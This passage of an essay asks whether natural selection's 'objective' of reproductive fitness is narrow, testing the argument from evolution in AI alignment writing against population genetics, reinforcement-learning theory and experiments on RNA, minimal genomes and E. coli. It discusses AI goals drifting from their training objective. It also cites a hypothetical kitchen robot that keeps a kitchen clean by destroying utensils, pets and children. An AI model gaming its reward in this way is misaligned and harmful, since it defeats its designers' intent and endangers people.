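# Whether inclusive genetic fitness is a narrow objective

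## The argument from evolution and what fitness means

Writers on artificial intelligence often use the term "inclusive genetic fitness" for what natural selection favours, which is roughly an organism's success at getting copies of its genes into later generations, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The term comes up in an analogy between evolution and the training of AI systems, usually known as the argument from evolution. The argument has three steps. First, natural selection shaped our ancestors according to one thing, reproductive success. Second, it produced creatures with broad abilities, who prove theorems and build rockets, and with many motives, including friendship, curiosity and a taste for sugar. Therefore, training an AI on a narrow objective need not produce a narrow system.

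Much of the wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he gave inclusive genetic fitness as an example of optimisation on "a very exact, very simple loss function". A loss function is a formula that measures a system's error during training, and training adjusts the system to reduce that error. Yudkowsky argued that humans do not pursue genetic fitness, so optimising hard on an exact formula does not by itself make that formula the resulting mind's goal.

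Later in the same list, he wrote that selection optimised hominids "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else", yet they became capable of landing on the Moon while their goals drifted away from fitness. He explains the difference by arguing that a false belief leads to failed predictions whatever the believer wants, so any process that rewards good predictions pushes towards the same general ways of finding things out. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases but diverges elsewhere.

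Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, defended the half of the argument that concerns motives. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he imagines a surgeon who offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that promotes reproduction more efficiently. Soares would refuse, and he expects most readers to refuse too, which suggests that people value the scenery for itself. He grants that people care a great deal about their children, but he doubts that they would stop caring if the children somehow moved to silicon without their genomes.

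The best-known recent statement of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book tells a parable, which *IABIED Book Review* summarises, about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One reasons that evolution selects for genetic fitness, so humans will eat only for nourishment and have sex only for offspring. The other expects humans to have a collection of drives that only correlated with fitness in the past. The second alien turns out to be right, because humans use contraception and eat sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, adds a reason why such drives come first. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before any squirrel had a brain that could connect winter, food and mating, so they evolved a simple urge to hoard nuts.

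The supplement describes passing on genes as the "single, unified objective" of our ancestors' training, though a footnote on the same page adds that natural selection is not a particularly simple or unified process. This qualification matters because the first step of the argument is open to two independent doubts. The first is that the objective was broad. Reproducing in a changing world full of competitors may require many kinds of ability, in which case human versatility is close to what selection favoured all along. The second is that there was no fixed objective, because an organism's fitness depends on its rivals, the mix of types around it and the environment, all of which change. Assessing these doubts requires a more precise concept of fitness than the AI literature usually provides.

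### Absolute and relative fitness

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in heritable traits that affect how many offspring they leave. The traits that go with more offspring become more common. Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, gives the example of a mutation in the gut bacterium *E. coli* that increases the activity of galactosidase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose. The mutation improves a population's adaptation to lactose-rich surroundings. Futuyma would like to abolish the slogan "survival of the fittest", because survival matters only as a means to reproduction.

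Biologists measure fitness in more than one way. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) define absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring that a type leaves over one complete life cycle. The count has to run from one stage of life to the same stage in the next generation, such as adult to adult or juvenile to juvenile, because otherwise it misses either the births or the deaths.

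The word "expect" matters because selection is a tendency that appears over many individuals and many trials. Luck governs what happens to any one individual, and a good mutation that arises in a single animal can easily disappear with it. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance of survival for a new mutation in a large, stable population, where ordinary members leave one surviving offspring each on average and carriers leave 1 + *s*. When *s* is small, the mutation escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. A mutation with a one per cent advantage therefore vanishes about 98 times in 100.

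Whether a type becomes more common depends on its relative fitness, which is its absolute fitness divided by that of a reference type or by the population's average fitness. For example, an asexual organism that dies after breeding might have two types, A and B, that start with ten individuals each. Each member of type A leaves three surviving offspring, and each member of type B leaves four.

| Generation | Type A | Type B | Type B's share |
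|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 3 | 270 | 640 | 70% |
| 5 | 2,430 | 10,240 | 81% |
| 7 | 21,870 | 163,840 | 88% |

Type A does very well by any absolute standard. Its numbers grow more than two-thousandfold, and it still shrinks from half of the population to about an eighth. The shares follow a simple rule that needs no head count:

next share = present share × own fitness ÷ average fitness

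In the first generation the average fitness is 3.5, so type B's share rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 4 ÷ 3.5, or 57 per cent. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses affects this result. If type A left 0.75 offspring on average and type B left one, the column of shares would be the same, although type A would be dying out and type B's numbers would stay at ten.

No real population could keep up the growth in the table for long. As Smith and colleagues point out, crowding always lowers absolute fitness as numbers rise, which is one reason population geneticists mostly assign relative fitnesses in their models and take total population size as given.

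"Leaves more offspring" is also ambiguous about time. Suppose one type of plant gives birth at a rate of 0.2 a day and dies at a rate of 0.1 a day, while another does both twice as fast. Each leaves two offspring in an average lifetime, so their absolute fitness per generation is equal. But the first type's numbers grow at a rate of 0.1 a day (births minus deaths) and the second's at 0.2. After a fire or flood that leaves plenty of empty ground, the faster type will take up more of it before the population recovers. Smith and colleagues discuss many such measures and argue that the choice among them can change a model's conclusions about what evolves. Fitness can still be defined precisely, but the "very exact" loss function of the analogy becomes exact only after somebody has specified which measure applies and in what circumstances.

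### Inclusive fitness

Organisms also affect the reproduction of others, some of which carry the same genes. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. It excludes offspring that the relatives would have had anyway. If a woman would have raised four children without her brother's help and raises five with it, only the fifth adds to his inclusive fitness.

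W. D. Hamilton, the British biologist who introduced the idea in 1964, gave a condition for when selection favours helping. It does so when

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost to the helper, in offspring forgone, and *B* is the benefit to the relative, in extra offspring. The relatedness *r* is roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene of the helper's, inherited from a common ancestor. For full siblings *r* is 1/2. If an animal gives up one offspring (*C* = 1) so that its full sibling can raise three more (*B* = 3), then *rB* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, and selection favours the help. For a half-sibling *r* is 1/4, so *rB* is only 0.75 and selection works against the same act.

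The rule follows from counting gene copies. Suppose a rare gene, present in one copy, inclines its carrier to make the sacrifice for a full sibling. The offspring the carrier forgoes would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so the act loses half a copy on average. The sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, and if it does, each of its offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting it, so three extra offspring add three-quarters of a copy on average. The gain exceeds the loss, so the gene spreads, even though each carrier that acts on it has fewer offspring of its own. Biologists disagree about how far organisms can be expected to maximise inclusive fitness in general.

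The word "copies" also needs some care. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum essay critical of the analogy, points out that the unit that matters is the heritable trait or factor, not the molecule that encodes it. An animal that carried nine spare genomes in each cell would have ten times as much DNA but no more descendants, and probably fewer. The phrase "inclusive genetic fitness" appears mainly in the AI literature. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls it a non-standard name and complains that it conflates the inclusive fitness of organisms with the frequency of genes. The difference matters little in most versions of the argument from evolution, since the writers mean that genes became common when they helped to produce more copies of themselves.

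All these measures describe what happens, not what evolution intends. Selection, in Futuyma's words, is "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate", and Soares agrees that evolution "is not really the sort of entity that can want". "Objective" is therefore shorthand for what the process systematically favours. The shorthand causes trouble only when a question depends on what was intended. In a comment on Soares's essay, the user TurnTrout observes that our ancestors' history fits "spread your genome" and "spread the information that makes you up, in any medium" equally well. The two always coincided in the ancestral past, and evolution had no intention that could settle which was the objective.

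### Three senses of "narrow"

People call an objective narrow for different reasons, and the argument from evolution can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

An objective may be narrow in the sense that it has a simple criterion, meaning a rule for scoring outcomes that can be stated briefly and names one kind of outcome. Fitness looks narrow in this sense, despite the qualifications about time and measure. A wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, recommends evolution as a case study because it has a "single clear criterion", relative reproductive fitness.

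The objective may also be narrow because performance counts in only a few kinds of situations, or because a few specialised skills are enough to score well. These two often go together, but they don't have to. A raincoat has to work in every sort of weather but only needs to keep water out. A barrister works in one kind of room, under strict rules, but to win she needs knowledge of the law, memory, timing and some sense of what the jurors are thinking.

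Winning at chess is a narrow objective in three respects. The criterion can be stated in one sentence. The situations are all positions on one board of 64 squares, under rules that both players know in advance. The abilities required are also limited. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it could do almost nothing except search chess positions. Winning did not require general competence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of circumstances, including unfamiliar ones.

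Reproduction, like winning at chess, is a criterion that can be stated briefly. The first doubt is whether it also resembles chess in involving few situations and few skills, and the last step of the argument depends on the answer. If our ancestors faced a wide range of situations that called for many abilities, then human breadth shows that a briefly stated criterion can go with a broad result, but not that a system trained on something like chess would also turn out broad.

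Defenders of the argument can partly reply that human ability reached beyond the range of ancestral situations, however wide that range was. Our distant ancestors never had to deal with skyscrapers or moon rockets, as the book's supplement notes in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, so selection cannot have written those skills into our genes directly. Yudkowsky thinks abilities normally extend beyond the situations that produced them, and gives the example that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. But a car's color doesn't affect how to drive it, whereas designing a rocket is very different from tracking game and managing allies. How readily a mind can extend its old skills to such a different task may depend a good deal on how varied its training was.

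Whether an objective is narrow, in any of these senses, is a separate question from whether it stays fixed. Chess has a narrow and fixed objective, because the goal is always checkmate, even though the openings that win tournaments change as players learn to answer them. A contest that moved from chess to draughts to Go, one game a month, would have a narrow objective each month, but that objective would keep changing. "Earn more money than anyone else in your lifetime" is a fixed objective but a broad one, since it could call on almost any ability a person has.

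The fitness rule "leaves more copies than its rivals" can hold in every generation while the trait ranking, the order in which selection favours the available traits in a given environment and population, changes completely. In Futuyma's example, bacteria gain from a more active enzyme where there is lactose to digest, but the same mutation is at best useless where there is none. Yudkowsky himself described both the constant rule and the shifting ranking in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He wrote that selection within each species is "purely obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness", yet foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to evade foxes. Writers on the subject still dispute which of the two should be called the objective.

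## The case that reproduction demands general competence

Reproductive success is a simple criterion. The claim that it is nevertheless a broad objective concerns what an organism must be able to do in order to score well. In its strongest form, the claim has four premises:

1. An organism has to solve many other problems before it can reproduce. An animal needs food and safety, usually a mate, often some way of rearing its young, and in social species allies.
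2. These problems vary from place to place and from year to year, and nobody could list them all in advance.
3. Rivals keep improving. The best forager in a population loses its advantage once the others forage equally well, and prey evolve new ways to escape.
4. A broadly competent organism copes with new problems better than one with a fixed stock of special skills.

If all four hold, only broadly competent organisms keep scoring well over many generations, so selection for reproduction amounts to selection for general competence.

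The claim that reproduction demands general competence depends less on the number of problems an animal faces than on variation and rivalry. Evolution could supply a separate device for each problem, such as a web for catching food or a shell for safety. But an animal with fifty such devices might still be helpless in a situation that suited none of them, and variation and rivalry would make any fixed set of devices outdated.

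### One reward in a complex environment

AI researchers have made a similar case about learning. The fullest version is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper that proposed that pursuing a single reward could account for most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Its framework is reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures its progress. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

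The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts only to minimise its hunger. To succeed, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It also needs enough social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. These abilities all serve the same goal, so nobody has to set a separate goal for each.

The paper also gives its own versions of the premises about variation and rivalry. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face polar bears or lions, locusts or war. One brain can't hold the knowledge needed for all these lives, so the child has to learn what its own life requires. A fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day, or suffer an injury or a drought, and must apply past experience to each new situation. Other agents also adapt, so an animal whose rivals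 learn from its behaviour may have to hide information or act unpredictably.

Silver and colleagues propose that general intelligence comes from "maximising a singular reward in a single, complex environment". They include reproductive success among the possible rewards and suggest that it helped to produce natural intelligence. They attribute a baby's initial brain to evolution and much of an adult's ability to learning during life.

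The quoted phrase attributes simplicity to the reward and breadth to the environment. The authors think the choice of reward may hardly matter. They imagine an agent that receives one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone, invent machines and found a company.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned in a smaller environment. Its reward in Go was simple, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory and to play safe when ahead. The same method applied to chess produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe. Neither game produced an agent that could persuade anyone, because persuasion plays no part in either game. The paper's own examples therefore fit the doubt about the argument from evolution quite well. A criterion that takes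 one sentence to state can require a few abilities or a great many, depending on the agent's environment.

Rajagopal (2023), in *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, summarises the hypothesis as the idea that simple rewards can lead to general intelligence if the environment is complex enough. Silver and Sutton returned to the theme in a 2025 paper on what they call the era of experience, described in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). They expect agents to learn mainly from data that they generate by acting in the world, and they expect these data eventually to far exceed the human-written data used to train today's systems. Agents would operate over long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world instead of human judgements made beforehand. Sutton presented the paper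 in a talk that Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). The proposal is about how to build AI and adds no new evidence about animals, but it makes the role of the environment more explicit, since the data come from the agent's interactions with it.

### Breadth as a range of environments

An older definition of intelligence makes the place of breadth exact. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the common features of ten definitions from psychology and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

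intelligence of agent *π* = the sum, over all environments *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simpler environments more weight. A complexity of ten bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and twenty bits gives about one in a million. Some weighting of this kind is needed because the sum covers infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not give a finite total.

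On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that collects every reward in one twenty-bit environment and none anywhere else would score only about 0.000001. To score well, an agent must succeed in many environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate the point with Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

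The reward, by contrast, stays simple. Legg and Hutter compare it to the treats a trainer gives an animal. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get more treats, but that may require performing a trick one day and solving a puzzle the next. Reproductive success could likewise remain the criterion while the tasks needed to achieve it vary.

But an organism's expected number of offspring in its own habitat is more like a single *V* in Legg and Hutter's sum, or an average over the few environments its lineage meets, than like the whole sum. A fish that breeds well in one lake has high fitness even if it would die in every other. Silver and colleagues would reply that a single environment is enough to require general competence if it is rich, since the natural world contains droughts, injuries and strangers. That may be true, but then the conclusion depends on how demanding the particular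 environment is.

A complex environment does not necessarily demand general competence. Legg and Hutter describe one full of intricate relationships between actions and observations in which the task is trivial, because the reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does. They suggest calling a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex. In those terms, the competence claim is that reproduction has no simple good solution, or at least none that keeps working as conditions and rivals change.

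Another weakness of the measure is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of reference computer. Hibbard (2014) showed in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a suitable choice can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the weighting favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest almost completely determine the score. So the breadth of the test depends on the weights as well as on the number of environments. In evolution, the weights come from history. A type of situation has more weight if it arises more often or affects survival and reproduction more, and a catastrophe that no ancestor met has no weight.

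### Objections and replies

In *Building artificial intelligence*, published by TechTalks, Herbert Roitblat argues that *Reward is enough* is circular because it treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

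Defenders can answer that the squirrel example is not circular, because memory can be measured separately from food. A researcher could test how well squirrels remember locations in a laboratory, then check whether those with better memories recover more nuts in winter. The objection is still a useful warning, because the claim that reproduction demands general competence is true by definition if "general competence" just means whatever enables an organism to leave many offspring. The claim is informative only if competence means success across many kinds of goals and circumstances, and an organism might reproduce without that.

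Roitblat also objects that reward can select only among behaviours that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero started with the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them, all supplied by its designers. A reader commenting on Roitblat's article replies that survival and reproduction shaped animals' built-in equipment too. Silver and colleagues accept that a newborn gazelle may need to flee from a lion before it has had time to learn anything.

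The reply explains where the equipment came from, but the abilities that reproduction demands may not be the ones that evolve. An environment may favor an ability for millions of years without the right mutations arising. Some abilities may also evolve without reproduction having required them. Roitblat cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's argument that some features are by-products, like the triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The architect wanted arches, which created the spaces, and artists later decorated them. If mathematical ability is a by-product of this sort, its existence does not show that reproduction ever required it.

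In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) raises a different objection. Silver and colleagues had also described a kitchen robot that, if rewarded for cleanliness, would develop perception, language and enough social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead keep the kitchen clean for ever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. Its designer might forbid this with a more careful reward, but Glukhov argues that a human would then have supplied much of the intelligence.

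An animal lineage that reproduces without parental care, or without mates, avoids problems that other animals need considerable ability to solve. No designer rules out such shortcuts, and selection favours them whenever they result in more surviving offspring.

Glukhov also stresses that abilities use energy and compete for an organism's limited resources. A web-building spider sees rather poorly but has an excellent sense of touch and vibration. Better eyes might help it catch more food, but they would take a lot of energy to maintain, and the spider hunts by feeling its web shake. He concludes that the resources an ability uses and the rewards it brings have no common unit, so no single reward can settle the trade-off.

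That conclusion seems too strong for evolution, because fitness provides a common unit. Energy spent on eyes and food caught by seeing both eventually affect the number of surviving offspring. But the spider does show that more ability is not always better. A defender of the competence claim has to show that an ability's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and listing its possible uses is not enough.

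His broader biological objection is less persuasive. He doubts that reproductive success could have driven evolution towards intelligence, because plants have the most biomass of any living things, with bacteria a distant second. But under the rule for relative fitness, a type spreads or shrinks according to how well it reproduces compared with other types in its own population, so plant biomass is weak evidence about selection among apes. A similar reply applies to his observation that humans usually bear one child at a time. Fitness depends on how many offspring survive, and a single child with prolonged care may have better prospects than each member of a large litter. Plants are evidence against the universal version of the claim, however, since they reproduce without anything like a squirrel's planning.

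### What cognition is for

Philosophers of biology have a more careful version of the link between ability and environment. In the book chapter *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) calls it the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with a complex environment. By "function" he means roughly the effect that explains why something exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. The thesis is meant to explain why a basic set of mental tools exists at all, and a review of the book in Times Higher Education notes that it does not depend on how the mental machinery works.

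The thesis extends far beyond clever animals, and Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* finds support for it in bacteria. Microbiologists already use the number of signalling proteins encoded in a bacterium's genome as an indication of how complex its surroundings are, though Lyon warns that the count is not always a reliable guide to how complex its behaviour is. The evidence suggests that an organism's machinery for handling information varies with what it has to deal with. But "cognition" is used so broadly here that a microbe has some if it responds to several chemicals, even if it can do little else.

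The thesis explains existing cognition by appeal to environmental complexity, but it does not imply that every complex environment will produce cognition. An organism can often deal with a complex world by ignoring most of it. For example, poison protects an animal whether or not the animal notices the predator, though the drawback is that the animal makes poison even when no predator is near.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, work out when paying attention beats such a blanket strategy. Their model compares two types of jellyfish. One has no way to detect predators and swims briskly all the time, which is safe but tiring. The other has touch receptors and can rest when it senses no danger, but it sometimes makes mistakes. The sensing type spreads if

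*G* × (share of safe moments it recognises) − *L* × (share of predators it misses) > cost of its senses

where *G* is the benefit of resting when no predator is present and *L* is the loss from failing to flee when one is. Both take account of how often predators appear. In one of the paper's illustrations, *G* is about 5 and *L* is 10, in units of fitness. Suppose a mutant recognises 70 per cent of safe moments and misses 30 per cent of predators. Its net benefit is 5 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3, or 0.5. In the model, senses of that accuracy cost about 1.05, so the mutant loses to the type that never stops swimming. A jellyfish that recognises 80 per cent of safe moments and misses only 10 per cent of predators gains 3.0 for a cost of about 2.1, and its type spreads.

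Here "high complexity" means that the two kinds of mistake matter almost equally, so no single behaviour is nearly always right. High complexity makes it easier for the sensing type to spread, as one would expect from the environmental complexity thesis. But the same change in the environment can improve cognition in one lineage and eliminate it in another, depending on what evolved earlier. If predators become deadlier, a lineage with good senses may evolve better ones, while a lineage with poor senses may do best to give them up and flee all the time.

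Turner and colleagues model a choice between two actions, which is much simpler than general competence, but the same weighing of gains and losses applies to larger abilities. A bigger brain or a longer childhood for learning has to add more to fitness than it takes away, while competing with whatever less demanding strategies are available.

### From some environments to reproduction in general

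If *Reward is enough* and the environmental complexity thesis are both right, then some environments reward general competence. This does not show that reproduction itself requires it, just as the existence of jobs that require a medical degree does not show that earning a living requires one. Bacteria reproduce in many environments using very few abilities.

Even where conditions change a great deal, individuals need not be versatile. If winters grow colder over a thousand generations, animals with thick fur can replace those with thin fur without any animal working anything out. And animals that can solve many problems may still lack human-level intelligence. Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that evolution on other planets could well produce creatures that learn, use tools and predict one another's behaviour, without producing the sort of mind we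 expect from science fiction.

However, critics of the argument from evolution need to show only that our own ancestors' circumstances rewarded general competence, not that the universal claim is true. This narrower claim is about a particular history, and it is true only if three conditions held.

Reproduction requires general competence only if circumstances change in ways that alter which behaviour is best. The changes must come too fast, or take too many forms, for a fixed behaviour or gradual genetic change to keep up. There must also be cues to learn from, since an animal cannot adjust to conditions it has no way to detect.

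For rivalry to favour general competence, competitors, predators or companions must keep making particular skills inadequate, and general competence must be the better response. If predators evolve to run faster, selection may simply favour faster prey. But a rival that can learn an opponent's habits can exploit any habit that is fixed.

Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. Turner and colleagues cite a blowfly whose retina alone uses 8 per cent of the animal's energy. Learning also takes time, during which an animal may starve or be eaten before it breeds. For selection to favour general competence, the gain in surviving offspring must outweigh these losses. The net gain must also be larger than that from the best less demanding alternative, which may be armour, poison or more eggs.

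## Organisms that reproduce with very little competence

Ways of reproducing that require less competence are often very successful. Most organisms have no nervous system, and many lineages have lost abilities that their ancestors had. The most extreme laboratory case involves a molecule.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, removed almost every obstacle to the reproduction of the genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. The genome is a strand of RNA, 4,217 nucleotides (chemical letters) long according to *Viruses and Evolution*. In nature, the strand has to encode a protein coat, a means of getting into and out of bacteria, and part of the enzyme that copies it. In the test tube, it did not have to encode any of these, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme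 ready-made.

They mixed the RNA with the purified enzyme and loose nucleotides, and let the enzyme make copies for a while. Then they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with the same ingredients but no RNA, and repeated this for 74 rounds. The copying was imperfect, so some strands lacked a stretch of the original. Shorter strands take less time to copy, so by each transfer they had multiplied more than the longer ones and made up more of the sample.

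*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that by the last round the RNA had lost all three of its genes but had kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the enzyme would not have copied a strand without this sequence. Chang Liu, in the review *Protein engineering*, reports that the shortened molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. If enzyme and nucleotides never ran short, one short strand would double 15 times, to about 33,000 copies, in the time the ancestor took to double once.

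The RNA in the tube, like foxes and squirrels, was selected for leaving more copies than its rivals. But its surroundings supplied nearly everything it needed, so it only had to fit the enzyme. The experimenters also tried adding a little ethidium bromide, a dye that interferes with copying. Within 25 rounds the RNA acquired three small mutations and became more resistant to the dye, but it did not become more versatile.

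### Genomes that shrink inside hosts

Some cells depend on another organism much as a strand of RNA in a tube of purified enzyme depends on experimenters. A defender of the competence claim can fairly object that the RNA does not support itself, but the cells show that similar dependence occurs in nature.

*Nanoarchaeum equitans* is an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. It lives attached to a larger archaeon near hot vents on the sea floor. According to *Nano-Sized and Filterable Bacteria and Archaea*, it cannot grow without this host and has lost key genes for making vitamins and amino acids. *Characterization of a Single-Stranded DNA-Binding-Like Protein from Nanoarchaeum equitans* notes that it still has a full set of enzymes for copying and repairing its DNA, in a genome of only 490,885 base pairs. By comparison, the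 *E. coli* genome has several million base pairs.

In 2025 a team led by Takuro Nakayama at the University of Tsukuba reported an archaeon, *Candidatus* Sukunaarchaeum mirabile, with less than half as much DNA as *Nanoarchaeum*. Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) describes how the team found it by accident. They had sequenced every genome associated with a single plankton cell from Pacific seawater, and one was a circle of 238,000 base pairs. They suspected a fault in the software that pieces genomes together, but other sequencing methods and programs produced the same circle.

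More than half of Sukunaarchaeum's genome encodes machinery for replication. The organism has only 189 genes, according to Europa Press' *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes* (2026). Researchers found no recognisable genes for processing nutrients, or for building molecules other than those it needs to reproduce. It appears to copy itself and depend on a host for nearly everything else.

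Nobody has seen the cell or identified its host. A large part of its genome matches no known sequence. Nakayama's team thinks this part encodes large membrane proteins that help the cell interact with its host. Puri López-García, a microbial ecologist who did not take part in the work, mentions a slim possibility that some of these genes are the missing metabolic ones, changed beyond recognition.

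Some bacteria that live inside insects have even smaller genomes, but they have specialised in the opposite way. *Carsonella ruddii*, with about 159,000 base pairs, still makes nutrients for its host but has lost much of its ability to reproduce on its own. It leaves descendants because it is useful to its host, which provides the rest of what it needs to reproduce. *Morphology, ultrastructure, genomics, and phylogeny of Euplotes vanleeuwenhoeki sp. nov*, which describes a similar bacterium, adds that the tiniest genomes occur in what seem to be ancient partnerships, in which the hosts have evolved to support their bacteria.

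This way of life may be very common. López-García suggests that between a quarter and a half of bacterial species may belong to groups that live as parasites on other cells. *Marked Genome Reduction Driven by a Parasitic Lifestyle* (Nakayama, Harada and colleagues, 2025) describes two more probable parasites, both bacteria with shrunken genomes, from the plankton species that led to the discovery of Sukunaarchaeum.

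### Twelve populations on glucose

A shrunken genome shows that the lineage could do without the lost abilities, but not that they were a burden. Selection may have favoured losing them because they used energy, or they may have made no difference, so mutations that broke them accumulated. A long experiment with *E. coli* makes it possible to tell these explanations apart.

The biologist Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment with *E. coli* in 1988, using 12 populations founded from two almost identical strains. Each population lives at 37 °C in a flask with 10 millilitres of the same medium, in which glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. Every day the experimenters move a hundredth of the bacteria into fresh medium, where they multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. By generation 20,000 their fitness in competition on glucose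 had risen by about 70 per cent, and it rose further after that.

The flasks offer very few situations, so one might expect the bacteria in them to become narrow specialists. *The Origins of Specialization*, a 2014 essay on the experiment, reports a colleague's reply to a graduate student who wondered whether this had happened: "You've selected for streamlined *E. coli* that have scuttled unused functions."

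Cooper and Lenski (2000) seemed to confirm this. They put the bacteria on plates with many different foods and measured respiration, the process by which cells get energy from food. Respiration had fallen sharply on many of the foods absent from the flasks. The declines came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest, and followed a similar pattern in separate populations. This suggested that the mutations that helped on glucose also impaired the use of other foods. Some of the populations had evolved defects in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. If unused genes had been decaying by chance, these "mutator" populations should have declined much more than the others, but at that stage the difference was small.

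Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found that the evolved bacteria scored worse than their ancestor even on glucose, the food on which they had clearly improved. Respiration on the plates was evidently a poor guide to growth, so Leiby and Marx measured growth rates directly, in shaken medium much like that in the flasks. The table shows in how many combinations of strain and food the evolved bacteria grew faster or slower than the ancestor. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

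| Strains tested | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| All, generation 20,000 | 165 | 99 |
| All, generation 50,000 | 119 | 167 |
| Non-mutators, generation 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, generation 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined. Losses outnumbered gains only later, and mainly in the mutators. The non-mutators still had more gains than losses after 50,000 generations. Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods on which the earlier test had shown declines, so their counts probably overstate the losses.

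They concluded that most of the decline came from the decay of unused functions. A test at a lower temperature, 30 °C, supports this. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures. In 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator strain had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, it could grow on that food at 30 °C. The same was true in 6 of 23 cases for non-mutators. There were also trade-offs. Every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, which chance decay is unlikely to have produced.

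"The Origins of Specialization" offers an explanation for why so much survived. A bacterium with only glucose to eat has to build its other components from it, and some of the reactions involved also help it live on other foods. Selection continued to preserve most of the chemistry of Lenski's bacteria, which received sugar and a few salts, while Spiegelman's RNA received finished parts and lost its genes. How much an organism can lose and still reproduce depends on what its surroundings supply, even when those surroundings never change.

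The bacteria also gained new abilities. The medium had always contained citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food in those conditions, and after more than 30,000 generations one population evolved the ability to eat it. Another population split into two types that have coexisted for over 40,000 generations, one of which lives partly on the remains of the other's dead cells. So even in a constant medium, bacteria could gain fitness in more than one way. But eating a second food is far from general competence. A 70 per cent rise in fitness required the bacteria to grow better in a flask, where solving unfamiliar problems gave them no advantage.

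### The price of brains and learning

Lenski's bacteria lost little by keeping abilities they did not use. Animals lose more by maintaining a nervous system, and two breeding experiments have measured part of that loss.

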